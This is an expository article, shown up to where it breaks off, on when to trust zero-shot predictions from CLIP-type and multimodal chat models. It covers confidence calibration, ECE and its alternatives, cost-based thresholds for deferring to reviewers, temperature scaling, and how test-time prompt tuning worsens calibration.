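# When to trust zero-shot predictions from multimodal models

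## Zero-shot predictions, confidence and the decision to defer

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that handles more than one kind of input, most often images together with text. Many such models can make zero-shot predictions, which are outputs on tasks for which the model had no task-specific training examples. For example, someone with ten thousand photographs of damaged roofs can type in a few category names, or a question, and get an answer for every photograph without first collecting hand-labelled examples.

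A vision-language model is any model that relates images and text, and two types are widely used. A CLIP-type model scores how well an image matches each of several text descriptions and picks the best match. A multimodal chat model is a language model that takes images as input and answers in text. Both make mistakes, so the user has to decide which answers to act on and which to defer, meaning pass to a person or another system. The usual guide is the model's confidence, a number that is supposed to be the probability that the prediction is right. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes accepting a prediction if its confidence meets a threshold and flagging it otherwise. The paper also reports that vision-language models often produce confident predictions that are wrong, and a threshold does not catch these errors.

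### How a CLIP-type model gets its percentage

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The model learned to match images with their texts in batches of 32,768 pairs. This training pushed the embeddings of true pairs to point in similar directions and the embeddings of false pairs apart. Cosine similarity measures how similar the directions are, and is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

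Classification reuses this skill. The user writes one text per class, typically "A photo of a wolf." and so on. The model embeds the image and all the texts, takes the cosine similarity between the image and each text, multiplies each similarity by 100, and puts the results through a function called softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. If $s_c$ is the similarity for class $c$, its share is

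$$p_c = \frac{e^{100\,s_c}}{\sum_j e^{100\,s_j}}$$

The class with the largest share is the prediction, and that share is its confidence. The multiplied similarities are called logits. The model learned the multiplier during training, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 because larger values made training unstable. Nobody chose the multiplier to make the shares match how often the model is right on a user's task.

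Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.28 with "wolf" and 0.25 with "fox". The logits are 28 and 25. They lie 3 apart, $e^3$ is about 20, and so the odds are about 20 to 1 and the confidence in "wolf" is about 95%. A gap of 0.03 between two similarities has become near-certainty. With a multiplier of 50 the same image would get 82%, and "wolf" would still win. (Temperature scaling, a common repair, makes use of this by dividing all the logits by one number.)

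The formula uses only the differences between similarities. A photograph of a toaster might match both descriptions badly, at 0.18 and 0.15, and the formula would still give 95% for "wolf". The list of classes also matters. Adding "coyote" to the first example with a similarity of 0.27 lowers the confidence in "wolf" from 95% to about 71%, although neither the image nor its match with "wolf" has changed. The percentage is therefore a share among the texts the user chose, and it is a probability of being right only if those texts are good and the multiplier suits the task.

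Radford and colleagues showed how much CLIP's accuracy can depend on the captions it chooses from. They gave it at least six captions for each of 515 surveillance camera images, and it chose correctly 91.8% of the time. When they added a caption that was nearly right, such as one describing a red car when the car in the image was white, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the nearly right caption for 40.7% of the images. A user who writes a short list of very different categories is therefore giving the model an easier task.

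Wording also affects accuracy. "Boxer" in a list of pet breeds means a dog, but the text encoder receives only the word, which could also mean an athlete. Adding "A photo of a" before each class name raised accuracy by 1.3% on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories.

CLIP's zero-shot accuracy varies widely between tasks. In tests by Dong and colleagues, it was 88% on breeds of cats and dogs, 42% on satellite images and 24% on types of aircraft. A user with a new task doesn't know in advance which of these it resembles.

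### Where a chat model's confidence comes from

A multimodal chat model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens, rather than assigning probabilities to a fixed list of classes. A user can estimate the model's confidence by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, by asking the model to state a confidence number along with its answer, or by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree.

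Token probabilities, stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers don't necessarily equal the chance of being right. A token probability describes how likely a piece of wording is, a stated confidence is itself generated text, and repeated answers can all make the same mistake. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) reports that multimodal models frequently give incorrect answers with high certainty. It also describes a difficulty that text-only models don't have. A wrong answer may come from misreading the image or from reasoning badly about an image the model read correctly, and a single confidence number mixes the two. For text-only models, *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) compares several ways to extract confidence. Its zero-shot classifiers were competitive with a comparison system in accuracy and in distinguishing right answers from wrong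 ones, but their raw confidence values generally matched their actual accuracy less closely.

That last result depends on a distinction between two things one might want from a confidence score.

### Calibration, and what it leaves out

The first is calibration, or agreement between confidence and accuracy. Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, a calibrated model gets 80 right. If it gets fewer right, it is overconfident. Nobody can check calibration on a single prediction, which is simply right or wrong, so the usual measure sorts predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, with each bin weighted by its size:

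$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of predictions, $|B_m|$ is the number in bin $m$, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. In a set of 100 predictions, suppose 60 have a confidence of 0.95 and 45 of those (75%) are right. The other 40 have a confidence of 0.65, and 24 of those (60%) are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. Levine and colleagues measured nine versions of CLIP without any correction and found average ECEs between 3% and 27%.

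ECE is a useful summary, but it can be misleadingly low because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin can cancel. For example, half the predictions in the top bin might have a confidence of 0.91 and be right 99% of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.99 and are right 91% of the time. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are then both 0.95, so it adds nothing to the ECE. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites a 2019 proof that binned ECE can be zero for a miscalibrated model.

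Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) object in *Beyond ECE* that ECE gives a gap of 0.05 the same weight at a confidence of 0.55 as at 0.95. The true error rate is 50% instead of the expected 45% in the first case, but 10% instead of 5% in the second. That is twice as many errors as expected, among the predictions that the user is most likely to accept unchecked. Their alternative, the calibrated size ratio, sums $1/(1-\text{confidence})$ over the wrong predictions and divides by the total number of predictions, so an error at 0.95 counts for 20 and an error at 0.65 for about 3. A calibrated model scores about 1. The 100 predictions above score about 3.5, which means you would expect errors like these from a calibrated set three and a half times as large. They also prove that a dataset with even one error can have an ECE below $1/N$ and an arbitrarily large ratio.

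Confidence should also rank predictions, with right answers getting higher confidence than wrong ones. A model can be perfectly calibrated and still have no ability to rank. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.70 to every prediction has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the 30% that are wrong.

The common measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for random ranking. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compares two imaginary models that forecast share prices. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever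 it is wrong. Model A has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Model B has an ECE of 0.4, which is very poor, and an AUROC of 1. An investor who acts only on B's 0.6 forecasts never acts on a wrong one, while each of A's forecasts has a 5% chance of being wrong. Galil and colleagues also measured 523 real image classifiers and found that the best at ranking was not always the best calibrated.

Near-constant confidence does occur in practice. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, Erol (2026) put 2,000 questions about images to a version of Alibaba's chat model Qwen2.5-VL-7B compressed to run on small hardware. Confidence, computed from token probabilities, averaged 0.999, but only 55.6% of the answers were right, for an ECE of 0.443. The same model then wrote captions for 2,000 other images. Its confidence was again near the maximum throughout, about 91% of the captions counted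 as correct, and the ECE was 0.087. The ECE was about five times lower for captions only because they were easier to get right. A second, much smaller model in the study was overconfident on the questions and badly underconfident on the captions.

These figures call for some caution because Erol's marking was coarse (a caption passed if it shared a single content word with the reference) and short answers may push token probabilities towards 1 however reliable the model is. Binning the results also doesn't rule out that tiny differences in confidence above 0.99 still rank the answers usefully. But a user who set the threshold at 0.9 or 0.95 would have accepted all 2,000 answers, of which 888 were wrong.

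### When to accept

How high should the threshold be? That depends on what a mistake costs compared with what a check costs. Let a review cost $r$ and an error cost $e$, in any common unit, and assume for now that the reviewer is always right. If a prediction has probability $p$ of being right, accepting it costs $(1-p)\,e$ on average, and deferring it costs $r$. Accepting is cheaper when $(1-p)\,e < r$, which rearranges to

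$$p > 1 - \frac{r}{e}$$

If a review costs 1 and an error costs 20, the threshold for accepting a prediction is 0.95. If an error costs only 5, it is 0.80. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, trace this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow. They set the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of a review at $c$, and defer when the top class has a probability of at most $1-c$. They also point out that the rule doesn't require full calibration. With a threshold of 0.80, the user accepts a prediction whether its true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so they only need to know which side of the threshold the probability falls on.

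The $p$ in the rule is the true probability, but the user has only the model's confidence. Suppose that predictions with a stated confidence of 0.95 are right only 75% of the time, as in the earlier example, and that the threshold is just below 0.95. Each accepted prediction then has an expected loss of 0.25 × 20 = 5, compared with 1 for a review, so the user would do better to have a person review every prediction.

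Underconfidence also costs money, but an unnecessary review wastes at most the price of the review, which is 1. A wrong acceptance can cost 19 more than the review that would have caught it. Where errors are expensive, overconfidence near the threshold is therefore the greater concern, and an average over the whole range of confidence may be a poor measure of it. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities. It cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule did badly when the estimates contained significant error, and who proposed a separate threshold for each class.

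The assumption that reviewers are always right also needs checking. Radford and colleagues asked five people to identify the breed in each of 3,669 photographs of cats and dogs, choosing from 37 breeds without seeing any examples. The people averaged 53.7% accuracy, and CLIP reached 93.5%. Even when people chose to guess instead of answering "I don't know", they were right only 69.7% of the time. If a reviewer errs on a share $q$ of the deferred inputs, the expected cost of a review is $r + qe$, and the threshold drops to $1 - r/e - q$. If the reviewer is wrong one time in ten, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.85. For the untrained people in the pet experiment, it would be a little under 0.5, which in effect means not using them as reviewers.

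They did seem to know when they didn't know the breed. One sample picture per breed raised their average accuracy to 75.7%, and almost all of the gain came on images they had been unsure about.

### Answer rate and selective risk

A threshold divides inputs into those the model handles and those that go elsewhere. The answer rate, which many papers call coverage, is the share of inputs on which the user accepts the prediction. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted predictions. If a user accepts 600 of 1,000 predictions and 12 of those 600 are wrong, the answer rate is 60% and the selective risk is 2%. At the earlier costs of 20 per error and 1 per review, the errors cost 240 and the 400 reviews cost 400. The total is 640, compared with 1,000 for reviewing everything.

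Selective risk is an average over all accepted predictions, but the rule applies to each one, so a selective risk of 2% doesn't mean that every accepted prediction is below the 5% limit for accepting. Suppose the 100 least confident of the 600 accepted predictions contain 8 of the 12 errors. Accepting those 100 costs 160 and reviewing them would cost 100, so the user should raise the threshold, which reduces the total cost to 580. This kind of saving requires confidence scores that rank the predictions. If confidence were constant, the user could only accept everything or nothing.

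Raising the confidence threshold usually lowers both the share of inputs a model answers and its error rate on those answers, and plotting one against the other shows the trade-off. Galil and colleagues plot this curve for a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The classifier is about 95% accurate if it answers everything and 99.5% accurate on the 80% of images where it is most confident. Better overall accuracy doesn't guarantee a better curve. Galil and colleagues also compare two ImageNet classifiers. The more accurate one, EfficientNet-V2-XL, does not exceed 95% accuracy at any answer rate, because too many of its errors are among its most confident predictions. The less accurate one, a version of ViT-B/32, exceeds 95% at every answer rate below 50%, so it is the better choice for someone who needs 95% accuracy and can review half the images.

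In practice a user often knows one of the two numbers in advance. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both versions of the problem. In the first, the user caps the selective risk and tries to answer as many inputs as possible. In the second, the user fixes the answer rate, because the number of reviewers is limited, and tries to make the selective risk as low as possible. For the first version, *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives an algorithm that takes a trained network and a desired error rate and finds a threshold that keeps to that rate with high probability.

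### The missing labels

Calculating any of the quantities above, from ECE to selective risk, requires labelled examples to determine which predictions are right. In ordinary supervised learning, the developer already has labelled examples and sets some aside to measure calibration and choose a threshold. People use zero-shot prediction largely to avoid labelling, but they would need labels to detect a gap between 95% and 75%.

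Even CLIP's developers did not really work without labelled examples. Radford and colleagues concede that they repeatedly checked performance on full validation sets while developing the model, often with thousands of examples, and that this is "unrealistic for true zero-shot scenarios". OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP lists any deployed use as out of scope. Even for image search in a constrained setting, it calls for thorough testing on images from the intended domain, with a fixed set of classes. One version of the model had about 6.4 million downloads in the month to late August 2026, according to its download page, and it seems unlikely that many of them led to such testing.

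A few labels can reveal gross overconfidence. Suppose a user checks twenty predictions drawn at random from those with a confidence of about 0.95. If the confidence matches the true accuracy, about one will be wrong. If the true accuracy is 75%, about five will be wrong, and the chance of seeing at most one error is only about 2%. Smaller gaps are harder to detect. At the costs above, accepting predictions that are 92% accurate already costs more on average than deferring (1.6 per prediction against 1), and it takes several hundred checked predictions to tell 92% from 95% with any reliability.

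A threshold chosen using labels from a public dataset may not work elsewhere because of distribution shift, a difference between the data used to set a model or threshold and the data it is used on. For example, CLIP reached only 88% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that is among the easiest tests of image recognition. A simple statistical model working on the raw pixels did better. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data and found almost no images that looked like MNIST digits. They call it naive to assume that a large and varied enough training set will make all future data familiar.

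Unlabelled images from the user's own task don't have this mismatch and are usually plentiful, but they can't show which answers are right. Methods that adapt a model to them can also make its confidence less reliable. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) documents cases in which adaptation raised the model's confidence in a prediction without changing the prediction, whether it was right or wrong.

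## Calibrating CLIP once for every task

Someone using CLIP on a new task usually has no labels for it, but labelled images for other tasks are easy to find. If a model were about equally overconfident on every task, its developer could measure the overconfidence on a public dataset and apply the same correction to every later task. This works surprisingly well for CLIP-type models, with a single number as the correction.

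### How temperature scaling works

The method is called temperature scaling. It divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. If $z_c$ is the logit for class $c$, the new share is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 moves the shares closer together, which lowers the confidence, while a temperature below 1 raises it. The order of the logits stays the same, so the predicted class and the accuracy don't change.

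The wolf image in the earlier example had logits of 28 for "wolf" and 25 for "fox". Dividing both by $T = 1.55$ shrinks the gap from 3 to about 1.94, so the odds fall from 20 to 1 to about 7 to 1, and the confidence drops from 95% to about 87%. Replacing CLIP's multiplier of 100 with about 65 would have the same effect.

To find $T$, the developer uses a set of labelled images and picks the value that minimises the sum of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the true class. This penalty is small for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Suppose 100 images all have the wolf's logit gap of 3, and the model is right on 87 of them. Without scaling, each right answer adds about 0.05 to the sum and each wrong one about 3.05, so the total is about 44. At $T = 1.55$ the penalties are about 0.13 and 2.07, and the total falls to about 39. A much higher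 temperature would raise the total again, because the penalties for the 87 right answers would grow by more than those for the 13 wrong answers would shrink. The total is lowest when confidence equals accuracy, at 87%. Real images have many different gaps, so a single temperature can only make confidence match accuracy on average.

### A temperature borrowed from ImageNet

Fitting $T$ requires labels, which the zero-shot user doesn't have. Levine and colleagues therefore used labels from ImageNet to find the best temperature for each of nine CLIP models, with the prompt "a photo of" plus the class name. They then applied each model's temperature unchanged to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs in 100 classes) and SUN397 (397 kinds of scene). For comparison, they also fitted temperatures with labels from these test datasets.

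The table gives the average ECE (in percent) over the three datasets for five of the models. The ViT models use a transformer to encode images, and ResNet-50 uses an older convolutional design. The LAION datasets hold 400 million and 2 billion image-text pairs, and YFCC15M holds about 15 million.

| Image encoder | Training data | No scaling | Temperature from ImageNet | Temperature fitted to the task |
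|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | LAION-400M | 6.34 | 2.22 | 0.91 |
| ViT-B-16 | LAION-2B | 4.65 | 2.96 | 0.98 |
| ViT-L-14 | LAION-400M | 6.68 | 1.36 | 0.72 |
| ViT-L-14 | LAION-2B | 3.17 | 2.38 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC15M | 26.69 | 7.60 | 2.61 |

The borrowed temperature helped all nine models, but by very different amounts. For the ViT-L-14 trained on LAION-400M, it achieved about 90% of the improvement that task labels would have brought, but only about a third for the same encoder trained on LAION-2B. The ResNet-50 improved the most in absolute terms, but even with the borrowed temperature it was worse calibrated than the ViT models were without scaling.

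A temperature fitted on ImageNet can also suit other tasks, such as classifying pictures of scenes. Levine and colleagues plotted ECE against temperature for two models and found that each model's best temperature was nearly the same for every dataset and prompt, although the number of classes ranged from 10 to 1,000. A plausible explanation is that the multiplier on the similarity scores is part of the model, so if training left it too large, it is too large on every task. The best temperature was about 1.55 for one model and about 1.35 for the other, so each model needs its own.

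### Is CLIP well calibrated without any correction?

Levine and colleagues concluded that CLIP is generally miscalibrated. Two years earlier, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) had called it "well-calibrated given its accuracy". That paper compared CLIP on ImageNet with several families of image classifiers that had all been trained on ImageNet images, so CLIP's result was impressive for a zero-shot model.

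The two papers tested different models. Minderer and colleagues used two that OpenAI had trained on its own images, while the nine in the later study were all trained on public datasets such as LAION. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) tested both kinds in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, comparing 51 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet classifiers. They found that the CLIP models were not consistently better calibrated than the classifiers, and that those trained on an 80-million-image part of LAION were much worse. They attribute the earlier favourable result mainly to its reliance on models trained on OpenAI's data.

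An extended version of that work, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024), has figures showing this for a single encoder, ViT-B/16. The temperatures come from half of ImageNet's validation images, and the tests use ImageNet variants, such as sketches and deliberately difficult photographs. ECE is in percent, rounded to whole points.

| Training data for ViT-B/16 | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
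|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collection | 5 | 6 |
| LAION-400M | 13 | 5 |
| LAION-2B | 13 | 5 |
| MetaCLIP-400M (curated) | 9 | 8 |
| DFN-2B (filtered) | 12 | 7 |

OpenAI's model starts out about as well calibrated as the LAION models are after temperature scaling, and scaling doesn't improve it. So the disagreement is largely about which models people mean by "CLIP". Users of LAION models should expect overconfidence and correct it, but copying a temperature of 1.55 from a paper about another model will probably make OpenAI's model underconfident.

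The encoder also affects calibration, but with no simple pattern. The larger ViT-L/14 had a higher ECE than the smaller encoder when trained on LAION-400M (17%), but a lower one when trained on LAION-2B (11%). Cleaner training data improved accuracy in most of these comparisons but didn't reliably improve calibration.

CLIP compares better with other models after scaling. In their first study, Tu and colleagues found that scaled zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than other scaled models of similar accuracy, both on ImageNet and on its variants. One variant, ImageNet-A, contains photographs chosen because a standard classifier gets them wrong. Scaling fitted on ordinary ImageNet images reduced CLIP's calibration error on ImageNet-A but had no clear benefit for the other models. The CLIP result is the opposite of what earlier work on temperature scaling would suggest, since corrections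 fitted on one kind of image often fail on another.

A low average ECE can hide tasks where CLIP is poorly calibrated. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested unmodified CLIP on some of the classes in each of eleven datasets and reports an average ECE of 4.43%, with values from 1.55% on everyday objects to 6.86% on textures and 9.12% on satellite images. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* found a similar spread for the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, from 3.14% on a re-collected ImageNet test set to 8.33% on ImageNet-A. Specialised models can be worse. *Calibration-Aware Prompt Learning for Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports "severe calibration errors" in CLIP-type models built for medical images, which often gave high confidence to wrong predictions.

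Some of the variation between papers comes from how ECE is measured. Levine and colleagues sorted predictions into 10 bins and Minderer and colleagues into 100. With more bins, each bin holds fewer predictions, so chance differences between confidence and accuracy raise the ECE. Minderer and colleagues found that this inflation is smaller for more accurate models. In one family of classifiers, changing only the number of bins changed whether the more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated than the less accurate ones. Comparisons within one table are therefore safer than comparisons between papers.

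Calibration is also only one reason to choose a model. Minderer and colleagues compared two classifiers, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.9 points lower. They added up the cost of errors and deferrals, and the more accurate model was cheaper at every deferral rate up to 70%. This comparison is a little unfair to calibration. It fixes the share of inputs to defer, so a model that is too confident across the board still defers the same images. Someone who accepts everything above 0.95 would suffer more from overconfidence. Still, temperature scaling can fix a general excess of confidence and can't fix a wrong prediction, so it seems sensible to pick the more accurate model and then scale it. (The EfficientNet model mentioned earlier is an exception.)

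### How far a temperature transfers

*An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence on borrowing. It tested 35 vision-language models and varied how much the images used to fit the temperature differed from those used to test it.

Temperatures fitted on CIFAR-10 substantially reduced ECE on two datasets with different classes, one of ImageNet sketches and one of paintings, cartoons and sculptures. When temperatures were fitted on broad categories such as "bag" and tested on narrow ones such as "backpack", or the reverse, calibration was a little worse than with matching categories but much better than with no scaling. Prompts mattered even less. A temperature fitted with one randomly chosen prompt worked for other prompts written by people and for descriptions written by a language model.

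Transfer worked better on some test sets than on others. Tu and colleagues measured how different the fitting images looked from the test images and found that this difference was only weakly related to the remaining calibration error. The similarity between the two sets of classes also mattered. A user choosing a public dataset should therefore look for similar categories as well as similar-looking images.

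Calibration needs very few images. The average ECE stopped improving after 40 to 50 randomly chosen images, even on tasks with 345 or 1,000 classes, where most classes had no image in the fitting set. This makes sense because calibration estimates only one number, and every image contributes to it, whatever its class.

Levine and colleagues found that temperatures fitted to the task did clearly better than borrowed ones, and the fifty-image result suggests that users can get most of that advantage by labeling fifty images of their own. Neither paper directly compares fitting on fifty of the user's own images with fitting on a large public dataset, but I expect the fifty to work better when the task looks unlike ImageNet.

 

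Fifty labels are enough to set a temperature but not to verify the result, which still takes several hundred.

Tu and colleagues also tried calibrating with generated images instead of real ones. GPT-3, a language model, wrote descriptions of each class, and the image generator Stable Diffusion turned them into pictures. The class in the description served as the label, so nobody had to label the pictures by hand. With one picture per narrow class, the average ECE on ImageNet sketches fell from 17% to 7%. Fitting on these pictures often matched or beat fitting on real photographs. Pictures made from broad class names worked less well.

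The gain was uneven. In a group of animal classes, ECE fell only from 22% to 12%, which is still too high for a user who needs to tell 95% from 85%. The method also requires a generator that can draw the classes correctly. The tests used ImageNet categories, which are mostly common animals and objects, so the results are weak evidence that the method would work on rare machine parts or tissue samples.

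### SigLIP and other newer models

Most of this evidence concerns models trained like CLIP, with the texts in a batch competing for each image. SigLIP, a later CLIP-type model, was trained to score each image-text pair separately with a sigmoid function. Tang and Jacob (2025) argue in *Language as a Label* that a single temperature helps SigLIP less because its training never made the classes compete. Its scores are therefore flatter and reflect how well a pair matches more than which class is best.

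Their experiment only weakly supports that claim. It used 285 photographs of people sitting, standing or walking, and SigLIP's best zero-shot accuracy in choosing among the three postures was about 37%, barely above chance. In the larger tests by Tu and colleagues, scaling reduced SigLIP's ECE from 8% to 5% for a ViT-B/16 encoder and from 7% to 4% for a ViT-L/16. These results are ordinary for a CLIP-type model and better than those for some models trained in the original way.

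ViTamin-L, a newer design, did much worse. It had the highest accuracy in that comparison, at 79%, but its ECE was 21% before scaling and 17% after. A user who chose it for its accuracy and relied on a temperature from ImageNet to correct its confidence would be badly misled.

### What one temperature cannot correct

A temperature corrects the average level of confidence. Minderer and colleagues note that the best value depends on both the model and the dataset, and that most classifiers become more overconfident as images move further from their training data. A temperature fitted on clean photographs will then be too low for blurred or unusual ones. This seems to affect CLIP-type models less than others, but the satellite and medical results suggest that it still affects them.

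A temperature can make confidence match accuracy on average but leave every class miscalibrated, even on the data used to fit it. Suppose a model labels 100 images "cat" and 100 "aircraft", all with 95% confidence. It is right about 99 of the "cat" images and 75 of the "aircraft" images, or 87% overall. Temperature scaling lowers all 200 confidences to 87%, and the ECE drops to zero. But the model is now underconfident by 12 points on "cat" predictions and still overconfident by 12 points on "aircraft" predictions.

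At the earlier costs of 1 per review and 20 per error, the user accepts predictions with at least 95% confidence. Before scaling, they accept all 200 predictions, and the 26 errors cost 520. After scaling, they review all 200 at a cost of 200. Accepting the cats and reviewing the aircraft would have cost only 120, but no single temperature can produce that decision because it adjusts both groups' confidence in the same way. Scaling also only lowers the toaster's confidence for "wolf" from 95% to 87%.

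Temperature scaling does little to improve the ranking of predictions by confidence either. With two classes it never changes the order, so a user who sends the least confident 20% to a reviewer will send the same images as before. With more classes the order can change. An image with one rival class 3 logits behind gets 95% confidence, and an image with ten rivals 5.5 logits behind gets 96%. At $T = 1.55$ these become 87% and 78%. The second image now has the lower confidence only because it has more rivals, since the calculation uses no information about whether either prediction is right.

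More flexible corrections need more labels. Vector scaling fits separate numbers for each class, and Tu and colleagues needed about 5,000 images to make it work on ImageNet. It also works only for the classes it was fitted on, so a new list of categories requires a new fit.

A temperature is also specific to one version of a model. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* includes results for CoOp, which uses labelled examples to tune the text prompts. On classes outside the tuning data, CoOp raised CLIP's average ECE from 4.43% to 12.45%, and temperature scaling brought it down only to 9.45%. On satellite images, the ECE was higher with scaling (15.13%) than without it (11.88%). The comparison is rough because the reported accuracies also differ. Temperature scaling can't change accuracy, so the two sets of figures probably come from different training runs. Tuning on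 unlabelled test images causes a similar problem. In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, one such method left CLIP with an average ECE of 6.74% even after temperature scaling, compared with 4.97% for the untuned model.

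## Adapting CLIP to unlabelled images

A user without labels usually has plenty of unlabelled images, and several methods use them to adapt CLIP to the task. Most of this work builds on test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which Shu, Nie and colleagues introduced in *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2022). TPT makes CLIP slightly more accurate but much more overconfident. Later methods remove most of the added overconfidence, but not on every task.

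### How test-time prompt tuning works

CLIP's text encoder turns each token of a prompt such as "a photo of a" into a list of numbers. These numbers don't have to match any real word, so a program can adjust them freely. TPT does this separately for every image. Han and Hwang (2025), in *D-TPT*, describe the usual set-up:

1. Make 63 altered copies of the image, for example by cropping it, and classify all 64 versions with the ordinary prompt.
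2. Keep the versions on which CLIP is most confident and drop the rest.
3. Average the class probabilities of the versions that remain.
4. Change the prompt's numbers by one small step that lowers the entropy of this average.
5. Classify the original image with the new prompt, then restore the old prompt for the next image.

Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread over the classes:

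$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

The entropy of a prediction is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. With two classes, it is 0.69 for a 50–50 split, 0.61 for 70–30 and 0.20 for 95–5.

The average prediction over the copies has low entropy only if CLIP confidently predicts the same class for each copy. TPT can therefore correct a mistake. If CLIP narrowly favours "fox" for the whole photograph but predicts "wolf" for the crops it is most confident about, the new prompt may lead it to label the whole photograph "wolf" too.

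The method is slow. For ten thousand photographs of roofs, the program must encode 640,000 images. It must also encode all the class texts again for each photograph, because the prompt changes every time.

### Why confidence rises on wrong answers too

Take one image and two classes. Let $p$ be the probability of the leading class and $g$ its lead over the other class in logits, so $g$ is positive. The entropy then changes with the lead as follows:

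$$\frac{dH}{dg} = -g\,p\,(1-p)$$

The right-hand side is always negative, so lowering the entropy means widening the lead. The formula doesn't include the true label, so if "wolf" leads, its probability rises whether the animal is a wolf or a fox. The entropy keeps falling as confidence rises, all the way to 100%.

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* that entropy minimisation lowered the entropy of CLIP's predictions by an average of 0.50 on images it classified correctly and 0.44 on images it got wrong. On photographs of textures, the wrong predictions had an average confidence of 61% after minimisation.

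Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *C-TPT*, measured how TPT affects calibration on eleven datasets, using the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. Average accuracy rose from 63.7% to 65.0%, while average ECE rose from 4.43% to 11.6%. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 42.4% and ECE from 7.40% to 21.5%.

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) harmed CLIP's calibration most where CLIP was least accurate. On textures and types of aircraft, most predictions were wrong but TPT made CLIP more confident in them, and expected calibration error (ECE) exceeded 16%. On everyday objects, where accuracy was above 90%, ECE fell from 5.50% to 4.51%, probably because untuned CLIP had been underconfident.

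Suppose an error costs a user 5 and a review costs 1, so the user accepts every prediction with a confidence of at least 0.80. If 100 satellite images have a confidence of 0.85 after TPT, and the gap between confidence and accuracy has its average value of 21.5 points, the user expects 15 errors but gets 36 or 37. These errors cost about 180, while reviewing all 100 images would have cost 100. With untuned CLIP's gap of 7.4 points, the errors would cost about 112, only slightly more than reviewing everything.

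Tuning also puts more images above the threshold. With one rival class, raising confidence from 0.70 to 0.80 requires the logit gap to grow by about 0.54. CLIP multiplies its similarities by 100, so the difference between the two similarities needs to grow by only about 0.005.

### Spreading the class texts apart

Yoon and colleagues tried to improve CLIP's calibration by changing the wording of ordinary prompts. They tested 80 hand-written templates, such as "a blurry photo of a" and "a sketch of a", on untuned CLIP. Templates with similar accuracy often had quite different ECEs. Ahamed, Miriya Thanthrige and colleagues (2025) give examples in *A-TPT* for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP on everyday objects. Putting just "a" before the class name gave an accuracy of 83.2% and an ECE of 5.66%, while "There are [class] objects" gave 81.1% and 9.25%.

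The better calibrated templates tended to place the class texts further apart in CLIP's embedding space. Yoon and colleagues measured this spread as the average distance of the $N$ class embeddings $t_i$ from their midpoint $\bar t$:

$$\text{spread} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \bar t - t_i \rVert$$

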